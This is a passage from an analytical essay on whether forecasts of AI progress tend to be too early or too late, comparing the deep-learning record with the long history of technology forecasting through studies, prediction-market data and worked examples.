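Scores also depend on whether anyone tries to improve them. Dillon found that some AI results fell short of forecasts because nobody seemed to have attempted the task. Reviewers who later follow up only the benchmarks that laboratories competed on will miss these overpredictions. The error on MATH is still real, since the contest named its benchmarks before the results came in. But these selection effects make errors on popular, deliberately difficult tests a poor guide to errors about AI abilities in general.

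### Bold predictions and missed deadlines

In the long record, much of the selection happens before anyone scores a forecast. Someone who expects nothing remarkable by 2050 has little reason to write a book about that year. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it after 2050 probably won't mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books is likely to find only the early ones.

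Collectors can also skew the record toward early dates. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's "yes" but left out Kapor's "no". Experts may also favor early dates, because people are more likely to enter a field if they are optimistic about it.

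AI Impacts estimates that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. The gap was larger in the field's early years. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, all six public predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median in Michie's 1972 survey was roughly 50 years.

The public statements also come from a narrow circle. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in one well-known graph came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. More cautious statements get quoted less. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little important military thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that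 this would leave about 15 years for people and computers to work together, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Counting only failed predictions adds another distortion. Adapting an example from AI Impacts, suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict when a machine will arrive. One says in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010 it still hasn't arrived, so six of the nine predictions have failed: all three 10-year predictions, two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Someone who looked only at failures would think people had expected the machine sooner than they did. Also, until the machine arrives, no prediction can turn out to have been too late.

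Deadlines make the record look even worse. An invention on Kahn and Wiener's list that arrived in 2001, just after the deadline, counts as a miss, the same as one that never arrived. A low success rate therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts were slightly early or entirely wrong.

But not all of the overprediction comes from selection. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied 202 active Metaculus forecasters and left out every event whose deadline had not passed. When these forecasters gave a 25% chance to events with a set date, such as election results, the events happened 23.2% of the time. When they gave a 25% chance to events that could happen at any time before a deadline, the events happened only 17.1% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast and balanced the topics.

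Their explanation is impatience. Metaculus awards points as soon as the result is known, so a forecaster who predicts an event may collect early if it happens, but has to wait for the deadline if it doesn't. Let p be the true chance that the event happens, q the chance that it happens early, and r the extra weight the forecaster puts on an early reward. Under a squared-error score, the forecast that serves the forecaster best is

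reported chance = (p + q × r) ÷ (1 + q × r)

With p = 50%, q = 20% and r = 0.5, this is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%. The incentive is probably stronger for a company leader, who can win investors with a bold date long before that date arrives.

Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a mental bias could cause the pattern, because it reverses when the question asks whether something will *not* happen. The reversal rules out a habit of leaning towards "yes", but not a habit of expecting change too soon, which would also produce it. Whatever the cause, the overprediction is real, and including events that came early would partly hide it. Most of these forecasts covered less than a year, so they don't show how large the error would be over decades.

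### A fairer comparison

To compare the two records fairly, a researcher would need complete lists of forecasts about AI and about other technologies, chosen before anyone knew the results. Ideally, the same people would make both sets of forecasts, looking equally far ahead and predicting the same kinds of outcome. Hoga and Lehmann favour asking whether something will have happened by a set date. Repeating the question for several dates gives most of the information in a full range of forecasts. The researcher could then score every forecast on those dates and record how far off each one was.

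In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose that tests of AI systems on past events include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. The same rule would help with old forecasts. In one set of test questions, at least 3.8% had an answer only because the event happened early, and in another at least 10% did. Paleka and colleagues also warn against drawing questions from the news, which reports far more of what happened than of what didn't.

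The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to this design. The same superforecasters erred in opposite directions on test scores and clean energy. They forecast both for set dates, so a preference for early events can't explain the difference.

Much larger samples show how forecasts perform when they aren't chosen for being striking. *The knowability of the future* (2026) examined about one million settled contracts from four prediction markets, where people trade on whether events will happen. The contracts covered 12 subjects and lasted from hours to years. Events that the markets priced at a given probability happened about that often, despite some systematic biases. This makes a strong general tendency to expect too much or too little unlikely. So when nearly all the forecasts in a collection miss in the same direction, we should ask how they were chosen.

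Good overall accuracy can hide errors in particular subjects, as Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a study of 429,000 contracts from two markets. Prices more than a month before the result were generally too close to 50%, so traders gave unlikely events too high a chance. Political prices were too close to 50% almost however long before the result they were taken. For example, a price implying 70% a week ahead corresponded to a chance of about 83%. None of the six subjects Le compared was technology. Traders also risk money and can correct each other's prices, unlike researchers who answer a survey once about the next 50 years.

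The complete samples for AI are much smaller. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed all its settled AI questions, 64 with a yes-or-no answer and 88 with a numerical one. The crowd's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In a simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The results are therefore consistent with no bias, but with only 64 questions they are also consistent with a moderate bias in either direction.

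## What is the case for using only the deep-learning record?

Someone who wants to correct an AI forecast by the deep-learning record alone can argue in four steps:

1. A new forecast about AI resembles past forecasts about deep learning more than it resembles forecasts about flying cars.
2. Forecasts about deep learning mostly erred in one direction, by expecting too little progress.
3. Whatever caused those errors still operates.
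4. The new forecast is therefore probably too late, and the forecaster should move it earlier.

Different people defend different steps of the argument. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, comes closest to making the claim of resemblance. Nardo says people can predict AI capabilities by extending a graph, but can't predict politics and culture that way, such as what Democrats will think about AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the claim about direction, that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that people have kept predicting AI was about to hit a wall, and that it never has. Ajeya Cotra (2023) drew a similar conclusion in *Language models surprised us*, writing that many experts would soon be surprised again.

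### What AI forecasts have in common

Progress in deep learning depends largely on computing power, data and money, which forecasters can measure. A flying car, by contrast, has to be safe, quiet, cheap and legal, and it needs somewhere to land, and no single quantity tracks progress on all of these.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks these inputs explain even the sudden improvement of coding agents in late 2025. Companies trained their models with more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step of a long task. A small drop in mistakes per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the whole task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 61% of the time.

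Overall progress has also been fairly regular. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. People predicting flying cars in 1960 had no comparable measure of past progress to extrapolate from.

The questions and the forecasters stay much the same too. Many questions are about the best score on a named benchmark by a named date, as in Steinhardt's 2021 contest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

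The resemblance is weaker for particular milestones than for overall progress. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. The Automated Coder is a particular milestone, so a forecaster could forecast the inputs correctly and still get its date wrong.

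Forecasters can also underestimate AI by underestimating what companies will spend on it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started with much higher estimates but lowered them after discussion. A commenter on Cotra's 2023 post quotes some of the arguments for low figures: training had cost about $10 million for several years, and large companies were cutting costs. Yet Nardo credits Kokotajlo with correctly predicting in 2021 that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to recoup training runs of over $100 million.

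### Straight lines and S-curves

One known cause of low forecasts is a misreading of how test scores grow. Suppose an AI's underlying ability rises by the same amount every year. Its score on a fixed test won't, because the test has a floor and a ceiling. The score barely moves while nearly all the questions are too hard. It climbs quickly once many questions are within reach, then flattens when few remain. The result is an S-shaped curve. In a common formula for this curve, the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each year:

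odds = score ÷ (1 − score)

At low scores the odds almost equal the score, so doubling one roughly doubles the other. This is why Todd says a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the formula, the same step takes an AI from 10% to about 18%, slightly less than Todd's 20%, because the ceiling already has some effect.

Suppose the odds double every six months, starting from a score of 2%. After six months, a forecaster notices that the score has risen by two points and expects it to keep rising by two points every half-year:

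| Years since the start | Actual score (S-curve) | Forecast (straight line) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 8% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 57% | 14% |
| 4 | 84% | 18% |
| 5 | 95% | 22% |

Six months after the forecast, the error is only two points and easy to overlook. Two years later it is 43 points. The forecaster expected a score of 57% to take about 13 years, but it took two and a half. That is a timing ratio of about 0.2, and several forecasts in the deep-learning record have similar ratios.

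Very low benchmark scores are especially misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a benchmark can be too hard to distinguish between models of different ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a score that rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to expect that meaningful progress would take years.

Near the ceiling, the same mistake makes forecasts too high. In the example above, the score rises by 33 points between two and a half and three and a half years. At that pace it would reach 100% ten months later, but on the S-curve it reaches only 89%. Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs. According to Epoch AI, some respondents to the 2025 survey expected rapid gains because they thought scores were on the steep part of the S-curve. But the best score was already 72%,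 past the 50% mark where an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% is steepest. The survey's median forecast was about seven points too high. On RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, some respondents predicted scores above the apparent maximum.

Misreading the curve therefore causes underprediction mainly on new, difficult benchmarks, where scores start low. Even there, it explains only part of the underprediction. Hypermind's forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. In odds, that is a rise from 0.145 to 1.08, or almost a doubling every year. Their forecast had the right shape, whether or not they thought in odds, but they underestimated the speed. The odds actually grew about 14-fold in the first year.

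The LEAP panel's forecast of time horizons looks similar. Wiblin says that the length of software task AI can complete doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. From the record of 1.5 hours in April 2026, these rates give very different figures for the end of the year:

doubling every seven months: about 3.4 hours

doubling every four months: about 6.4 hours

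The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Todd had predicted about six hours, and his forecast was on track in October. The comparison is approximate, because Wiblin's doubling times are for tasks that AI completes half the time, while the panel was asked about 80% success. But the panel's forecasts are what you would expect from people who correctly extended the long-run trend after it had already changed.

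If forecasts have been too low mainly because they relied on outdated growth rates, expecting them to stay too low means expecting progress to keep accelerating. Forecasts that extend a past trend will be about right once growth steadies and too high if it slows. The evidence on acceleration is mixed. By Wiblin's account, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a trend forecast from that month would have been only slightly too low.

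### One technology, a few surprises

Critics can object that the deep-learning record contains far fewer independent errors than it seems to, because nearly all the recent ones concern language models and a single advance can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. For example, the jump in MATH scores in June 2022 came from one paper. Cotra notes that the paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%, so some of that progress had already happened where forecasters couldn't see it.

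Even a single forecast can contain several related errors. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of *AI 2027* attributes the failure of an earlier model of AI timelines by Cotra mainly to one large error about how fast algorithms would improve. It adds that several smaller errors happened to be in the same direction. Counting each error as a separate case would greatly overstate the evidence.

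Defenders of the deep-learning record reply that AI surprised forecasters more than once, for partly different reasons. Better language models arrived in 2022, models trained to reason at length in late 2024, and useful coding agents in late 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* includes an example of a forecast that proved too low. In 2023 Jessica Taylor gave AI a puzzle about finding 20 words with a set pattern of repetitions. She predicted that by 2025 AI might solve that exact puzzle but would probably fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked the prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

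Forecasters were also surprised outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI reports that respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" by the end of the year, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give useful help to people with only basic training.

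The reply gives moderate support for the direction of the error. If forecasters were equally likely to err either way, three independent surprises would all point the same way a quarter of the time. And these three weren't fully independent, because each built on the models before it.

### Choosing the class after seeing the results

A more serious charge is that people favour the deep-learning record because they already know its results. In July 2021, a forecaster who checked which way AI forecasts usually erred would have come across Dillon's review of Metaculus questions, which found weak evidence of overprediction. Acting on that review would have meant moving AI forecasts slightly later, a month before Steinhardt set up the contest that showed the opposite. In 2023, a forecaster who relied on Alexander's review of the 2016 survey would have made no change.

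Forecasters also have plenty of room to choose what the class includes. Cotra observes that progress in language and programming came sooner than researchers expected in the 2016 survey, while progress in games and robotics came later. A class of "language models since 2020" will therefore show more underprediction than "AI since 2012". A class of famous public promises will show overprediction. Of the five that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, four were misses, and the only hit was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

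Such freedom can create a pattern out of nothing. Suppose AI forecasts have no bias, and someone can choose among five classes with three independent surprises each. The chance that at least one class has all its surprises pointing the same way is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

A defender can answer by counting only forecasts made after someone had proposed the class and said in which direction its forecasts err. Cotra did both in August 2023. She wrote that experts and superforecasters were still massively underestimating future spending on training, which would probably bring another leap in capability. The later evidence mostly supports her. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 and the LEAP panel both underestimated progress in mathematics, and the panel also underestimated progress in programming, but the AI Digest respondents got most of the 2025 benchmarks roughly right.

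This answers much of the charge, but only for the forecasts Cotra had in mind, which were about what language models would be able to do. It doesn't justify correcting forecasts about robots or self-driving cars, even though they also use deep learning.

### Have forecasters already learned?

If forecasters have corrected their own bias, moving their dates earlier would create a new error. Steinhardt's second set of predictions and the AI Digest survey suggest that some forecasters have improved. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped misreading growth curves and stopped averaging the faster trend with the slower one, and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

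But what one group learns doesn't necessarily reach another. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, which is about what it scored. In August 2025, after eight more months of progress, Todd predicted 32% for the end of *2026*, and most of the LEAP panel was even more cautious.

Panels also seem to revise their broader views slowly. LEAP twice asked its members to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These ratings concern social impact, so they are only indirect evidence about capability forecasts.

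Even people who follow AI closely and have raised their expectations can be surprised again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering, describes how two models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, did much better than a forecaster had expected. That alone would not have meant much, because some models are bound to be large jumps. But Opus 4.6 also did better than the forecaster expected after seeing the earlier two.

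Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 is a weaker example, because she decided within weeks that it was too low, before there was a final result. She raised her guess for the time horizon more than fourfold, but kept her 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Others had told her that 10% was rather high, and the new evidence persuaded her that it was about right. She did not go higher because research also needs judgement and creativity, and AI was still worse than people at both. She did not think that underestimating AI on one measure meant she had to change every other forecast by the same amount.

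### The approaches that failed

Deep learning is an approach that worked, among many that researchers have tried for building intelligent machines. Its record leaves out hopeful forecasts about the approaches that failed, so it may make AI forecasters look too cautious, just as a list of surviving companies makes investors look too cautious.

The objection would rule out using the deep-learning record in 2012, when nobody knew which approach would win, but a forecaster in 2026 does know. Salmon's rule allows a forecaster to split a class by anything that is relevant to the outcome and known beforehand, and deep learning's success so far meets both conditions. Past failures of other approaches are weak evidence about a milestone that requires only larger and better-trained models of the current kind.

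It is hard to tell which milestones those are. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he was calling the new coding agents a powerful alien tool. Wiblin recalls that other sceptics had thought agents would need major advances such as *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job. He could find no progress on continual learning in those two months, so agents evidently didn't need it to become useful.

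Progress on code that a computer can check may not be enough to produce an Automated Coder. Wiblin notes that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it often can with code, and that writing code is a shrinking part of the work at AI companies. He also cites METR's rule of thumb that, of the tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. If the tasks it never completes require a new approach, the relevant past cases include new approaches that failed, and the deep-learning record contains few of those.

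### Are the statistics reliable enough?

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, so it favours the deep-learning record only if that record's statistics are reliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they are. The project began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones and became an audit of the data behind such forecasts. It found that few records link a system's abilities to the resources behind it, that scores don't always stay comparable when a benchmark changes, and that many observations depend on a few sources.

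Relying on a few sources directly affects the error statistics. The LEAP question, Cotra's forecast and part of the Redwood post all use METR's measurements of time horizons. If METR's tasks overstate recent progress, all three forecasts will look too low for the same reason.

The statistics don't support correcting AI forecasts as a whole. The Metaculus review and the AI Progress Tournament gave no clear sign of an overall bias, and Prieto found none in 34 questions from an earlier series on the same site. But forecasts of benchmark scores were too low in the tournament and again in later panels. For forecasts of language-model capabilities by researchers, superforecasters and the public, the record is reliable enough to show the direction of the error but much less reliable about its size, which ranged from almost nothing in the AI Digest survey to several-fold on MATH.

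The rule also supports using a narrower class than "forecasts about deep learning". The type of forecaster matters too, so a narrower class would separate people who extend capability trends from people who judge by impression. Kokotajlo is in the first group. Nardo finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents. His misses were mostly about politics and culture, such as a predicted surge of AI propaganda. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that his later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Two documents by one person and his colleagues are too few for reliable statistics, but neither shows a habit of underpredicting progress that would justify moving his date of mid-2028 earlier.

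The deep-learning record is a better guide than the longer record for correcting the LEAP experts' forecasts. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, they thought artificial general intelligence was 80% likely to arrive before 2100, and their median date if it does was 2050. The question defined it as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Many of them had underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks within the previous year, which is a good reason to move their date earlier. The main doubt is whether errors over one or two years are good evidence about a forecast 24 years ahead.

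## What is the case for using the long record of technology forecasting?

The deep-learning era began only about 14 years ago. No forecast from it has yet run for 24 years, which is how far away the LEAP experts put artificial general intelligence. The long record has plenty of forecasts that old. The argument for correcting AI forecasts by it has three premises and a conclusion, and each has a defender:

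1. Every technology looks exceptional to the people close to it. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, tells a reader who thinks AI is different that people have always thought so.
2. Many technologies provide independent evidence, and a single technology doesn't. Brooks's examples range from domesticated animals to shipping containers.
3. Trends that have held for a decade often stop. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list the assumption that trends will continue among the errors of deep-learning researchers.
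4. A forecaster should therefore discount enthusiasm and move dates later. Scott Alexander does a little of this in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

### How much the premises prove

A reader asked Brooks whether adoption was speeding up, so that generative AI might become common in ten years when the car took 50. Brooks replied that there was no reason to think so except a wish to live in special times. That wish may explain why people believe adoption is speeding up, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

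Suppose that one technology in 20 really does spread unusually fast, and that insiders say so about 95% of those technologies and 90% of the others. When insiders say it about a new technology, the chance that they are right is

(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.053

Hearing from insiders raises the chance from 5% to 5.3%. If they nearly always say the same thing, a forecaster should ignore them but not assume the opposite. Measurements are better evidence. Alexander notes, for example, that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than personal-computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

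The second premise is statistically sound. A single advance in language models can make ten AI forecasts wrong at once, but it can't do the same to forecasts about ten unrelated technologies. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, all ten of those technologies would arrive later than forecast only about once in a thousand tries (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

Brooks's examples, however, are outcomes rather than forecasting errors. He writes that home electricity, air transport, container shipping and the others each took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. These examples suggest how long a forecaster should expect such a change to take, but they give no reason to correct a forecast that already assumes 50 years.

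Narayanan and Kapoor don't count how often trends stop. For a rough idea, suppose we know only how old a trend is, and are equally likely to be looking at it at any point in its life. The chance that it lasts another t years is then

age ÷ (age + t)

Deep learning has progressed rapidly for 14 years, so the chance that this progress lasts until mid-2028 is 14 ÷ 15.5, or about 90%, and the chance that it lasts until 2050 is 14 ÷ 38, or about 37%. The third premise is therefore a serious concern about the LEAP experts' date and a minor one about Kokotajlo's.

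Forecasters usually know more about a trend than how long it has lasted. Alexander, for example, expects the world to run short of computing power in about 2028, which could slow AI more than he predicts. A specific reason like that is more useful than the general fact that trends end. Some trends also last longer than sceptics expect, as Brooks found with Falcon 9 launches.

### Past victories over sceptics

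In an essay on overconfidence from about 2022, Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor accept that sceptics spent decades telling neural-network researchers what their systems could never do, and that the researchers proved them wrong. But they complain that the researchers came to treat every new doubt as the same mistake. When someone said that AI couldn't predict crime or job performance, the researchers assumed that this was another uninformed outsider who would soon have to back down.

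The earlier obstacles were technical, since researchers in the 1980s already had most of the core ideas but too little data and computing power. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the later obstacles were partly social. A team building software for car loans may struggle even to decide what the software should predict. Deep-learning researchers had also worked mostly on advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so they would declare a problem solved once the benchmark score was high, but one failure in a hospital or on a road can be a catastrophe.

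The essay is right that a series of wins against sceptics is evidence about problems like the ones already solved, and that the evidence is weaker the less a new problem resembles them. But following its advice would have made forecasts of test scores worse. The trends it warned against extending continued for at least four more years, and moving dates later would have made the forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament even less accurate. Its doubts about claims that AI would soon make professions obsolete have held up much better.

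### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species, to which the history of technology wouldn't apply. According to the description of *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, a 2026 Ezra Klein Show interview with Narayanan, they think past revolutionary technologies are similar enough to AI to provide a road map.

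They divide the rise of a technology into stages, which a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, illustrates with law. A new language model is an *invention*. A legal research tool built on it is an *innovation*. Persuading law firms to use the tool is *diffusion*, and most of the delay comes at this stage. Better models don't necessarily shorten the delay, because law firms have to change how they work.

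This argument gives no reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive late. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also think technical progress is easier to predict than social effects, and cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as an example. Anyone who cites them as a reason to forecast later dates for test scores has misread them.

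They haven't changed their minds about adoption since the results of 2026, but they now put the case for rapid progress in capabilities more strongly. In *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Kling (2026) quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task in the economy that someone can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as figuring out what to do next. In the abstract for a May 2026 talk, posted on SUpost (2026), Narayanan took seriously the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labour, but still expected its effects to unfold "gradually over decades".

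They have also qualified the theory. The 2025 guide said their framework would apply even if AI began to improve itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defended it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Still, the exception matters a great deal here, because an Automated Coder would be a step towards self-improvement.

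Their remaining doubts about capabilities come from tests of current systems. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes another paper Kapoor and Narayanan worked on, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Both findings may be good reasons to forecast a later date for an Automated Coder, since engineers do open-ended work and have to be reliable. But the findings are about current AI systems, and someone could accept them without any view on how forecasts of other technologies turned out.

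### A sceptic who gave dates

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict the year by which AI will have transformed the world, and regard such scenarios as part of a worldview they don't share. Brooks, by contrast, published dated predictions about cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and has promised to score them every year until 2050.

In Brooks (2019), "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or not before 2050. Brooks scores a NET prediction as accurate if the year arrives and the event hasn't happened, so "NET 2028" would be just as accurate if the event came in 2080 or never. Of his 18 predictions about cars, 15 have a NET date, three are NIML, and only one also has a BY date. This scoring can show that Brooks was too pessimistic about cars, but hardly ever that he was too optimistic.

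His comments make up for much of this. In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Then, in July, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more predictions early, which left 19 open. Here are some of them:

| 2018 prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
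|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date correct, second "in grave danger" |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, but he was far too hopeful about research funding |
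| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | First date correct, second too optimistic |

He now also calls his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036 at the earliest, wildly optimistic.

These results support using the long record for physical machines. Even Brooks, who is known for his scepticism, expected too much from robots, spacecraft and city governments. He isn't entirely neutral, since he sells warehouse robots and compares them favourably with Waymo's cars, but he had no reason to exaggerate how soon tourists would fly into space.

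His results for AI are harder to interpret. He predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But he describes these models as deep networks with many more layers. In the same 2018 list, he predicted that the popular press would announce by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, so he probably wasn't expecting the next big thing to be a bigger version of it.

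Only one of the 14 predictions in Brooks's AI table is about conversation. He expected that by 2025 an agent in general use would remember long-term context and not fall into obvious patterns. He scores this as too optimistic, because chatbots lack a proper lasting memory. A more generous judge might count notes saved between conversations as memory and call the prediction correct. The table has nothing on mathematics or programming, where other forecasters made their largest errors, so we can't tell from it whether Brooks would have made the same errors.

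He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements, such as Waymo's taxis, that look like what he said would take much longer but fall short of what companies promised. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the forecaster decides after the event which version of the technology he meant.

### Promoters, sales and computers

One objection to the long record is that it combines very different people and questions. The car executives who promised self-driving vehicles had products to sell, and Kurzweil was an enthusiast. Many of the recorded failures were also failures to sell or build something on a large scale. A researcher predicting a test score is in a different position from a salesman, and is answering a different question from someone predicting sales.

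A defender of the long record can point to Brooks, who overpredicted in areas where he had nothing to sell, and to the Japanese experts, who were answering a government survey. Many of the advances those experts expected had not come about 30 years later. Excluding promoters' forecasts would therefore reduce the overprediction but not eliminate it. The other half of the objection is stronger, and a forecaster can answer it only by separating capability forecasts from adoption forecasts.

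Another objection is that it is uncertain whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, since Fye and colleagues found that events arrived early as often as late. A defender can reply that their method left out events that never happened. That omission is a reason to give more weight to very late dates, but it doesn't justify adding a fixed number of years to a median.

Computing is the most awkward exception for anyone applying the long record to AI, because it is the field in that record that AI most resembles, and most of Albright's forecasts about it came true. The best reply is that computers could do new things long before most people used them for those things. According to Alexander, most jobs didn't use personal computers until about 20 years after they had become invaluable for those jobs. Brooks gives a similar example from software, which costs nothing to copy. Work on Linux,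 a free operating system, began in 1991, and every computer-science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

By Salmon's rule, the long record isn't a homogeneous class, because a forecast's chance of coming true depends on whether it concerns computing and whether it concerns use or capability. A forecaster knows both before the outcome, so even someone who insists on the broadest possible class has to split the record on both. Further splits may be necessary. Alexander attributes almost all of his probability of a delay longer than ten years to regulation, which suggests separating regulated work from the rest. But each split leaves fewer cases, and soon there are few besides the personal computer.

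### What superforecasters were thinking

The most direct evidence against using the long record seems to be the superforecasters' performance in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters have a reputation for starting from base rates, and they gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the results AI went on to achieve. If they arrived at those probabilities by treating AI as one more technology, using the long record has already failed in practice.

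The superforecasters' own explanations only partly support this. Peter McCluskey, who was one of them, recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That argument draws on the long record, but only on disappointments in AI itself, not on those in other technologies such as flying cars.

McCluskey also describes people who knew little about the subject. One of them thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on causation, he accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, even among the experts, whom the organisers had apparently chosen for having a respectable publication. A former Metaculus employee who asked superforecasters about AI timelines similarly found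 that many hardly knew the arguments for expecting AI to transform the world and showed no interest in them.

Other reasons had little to do with base rates for technology. The low forecasts of AI spending, for example, were based on recent training costs. One critic of superforecasters reports mostly hearing the argument that new technologies rarely cause extinction, which may be sensible for forecasting extinction but is irrelevant to forecasting a maths score.

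These accounts come from people who disagreed with the forecasters they describe, so they are probably unflattering. But they suggest how a base rate can do harm. McCluskey couldn't get the others to look closely enough at AI to understand why he disagreed. Once they had classed AI with earlier hype, they had an excuse not to check whether the systems worked this time.

The same caution helped superforecasters on clean energy, so the tournament is evidence against using the long record to correct forecasts of test scores, but for using it to correct forecasts of industrial technology.

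### Capability dates and adoption dates

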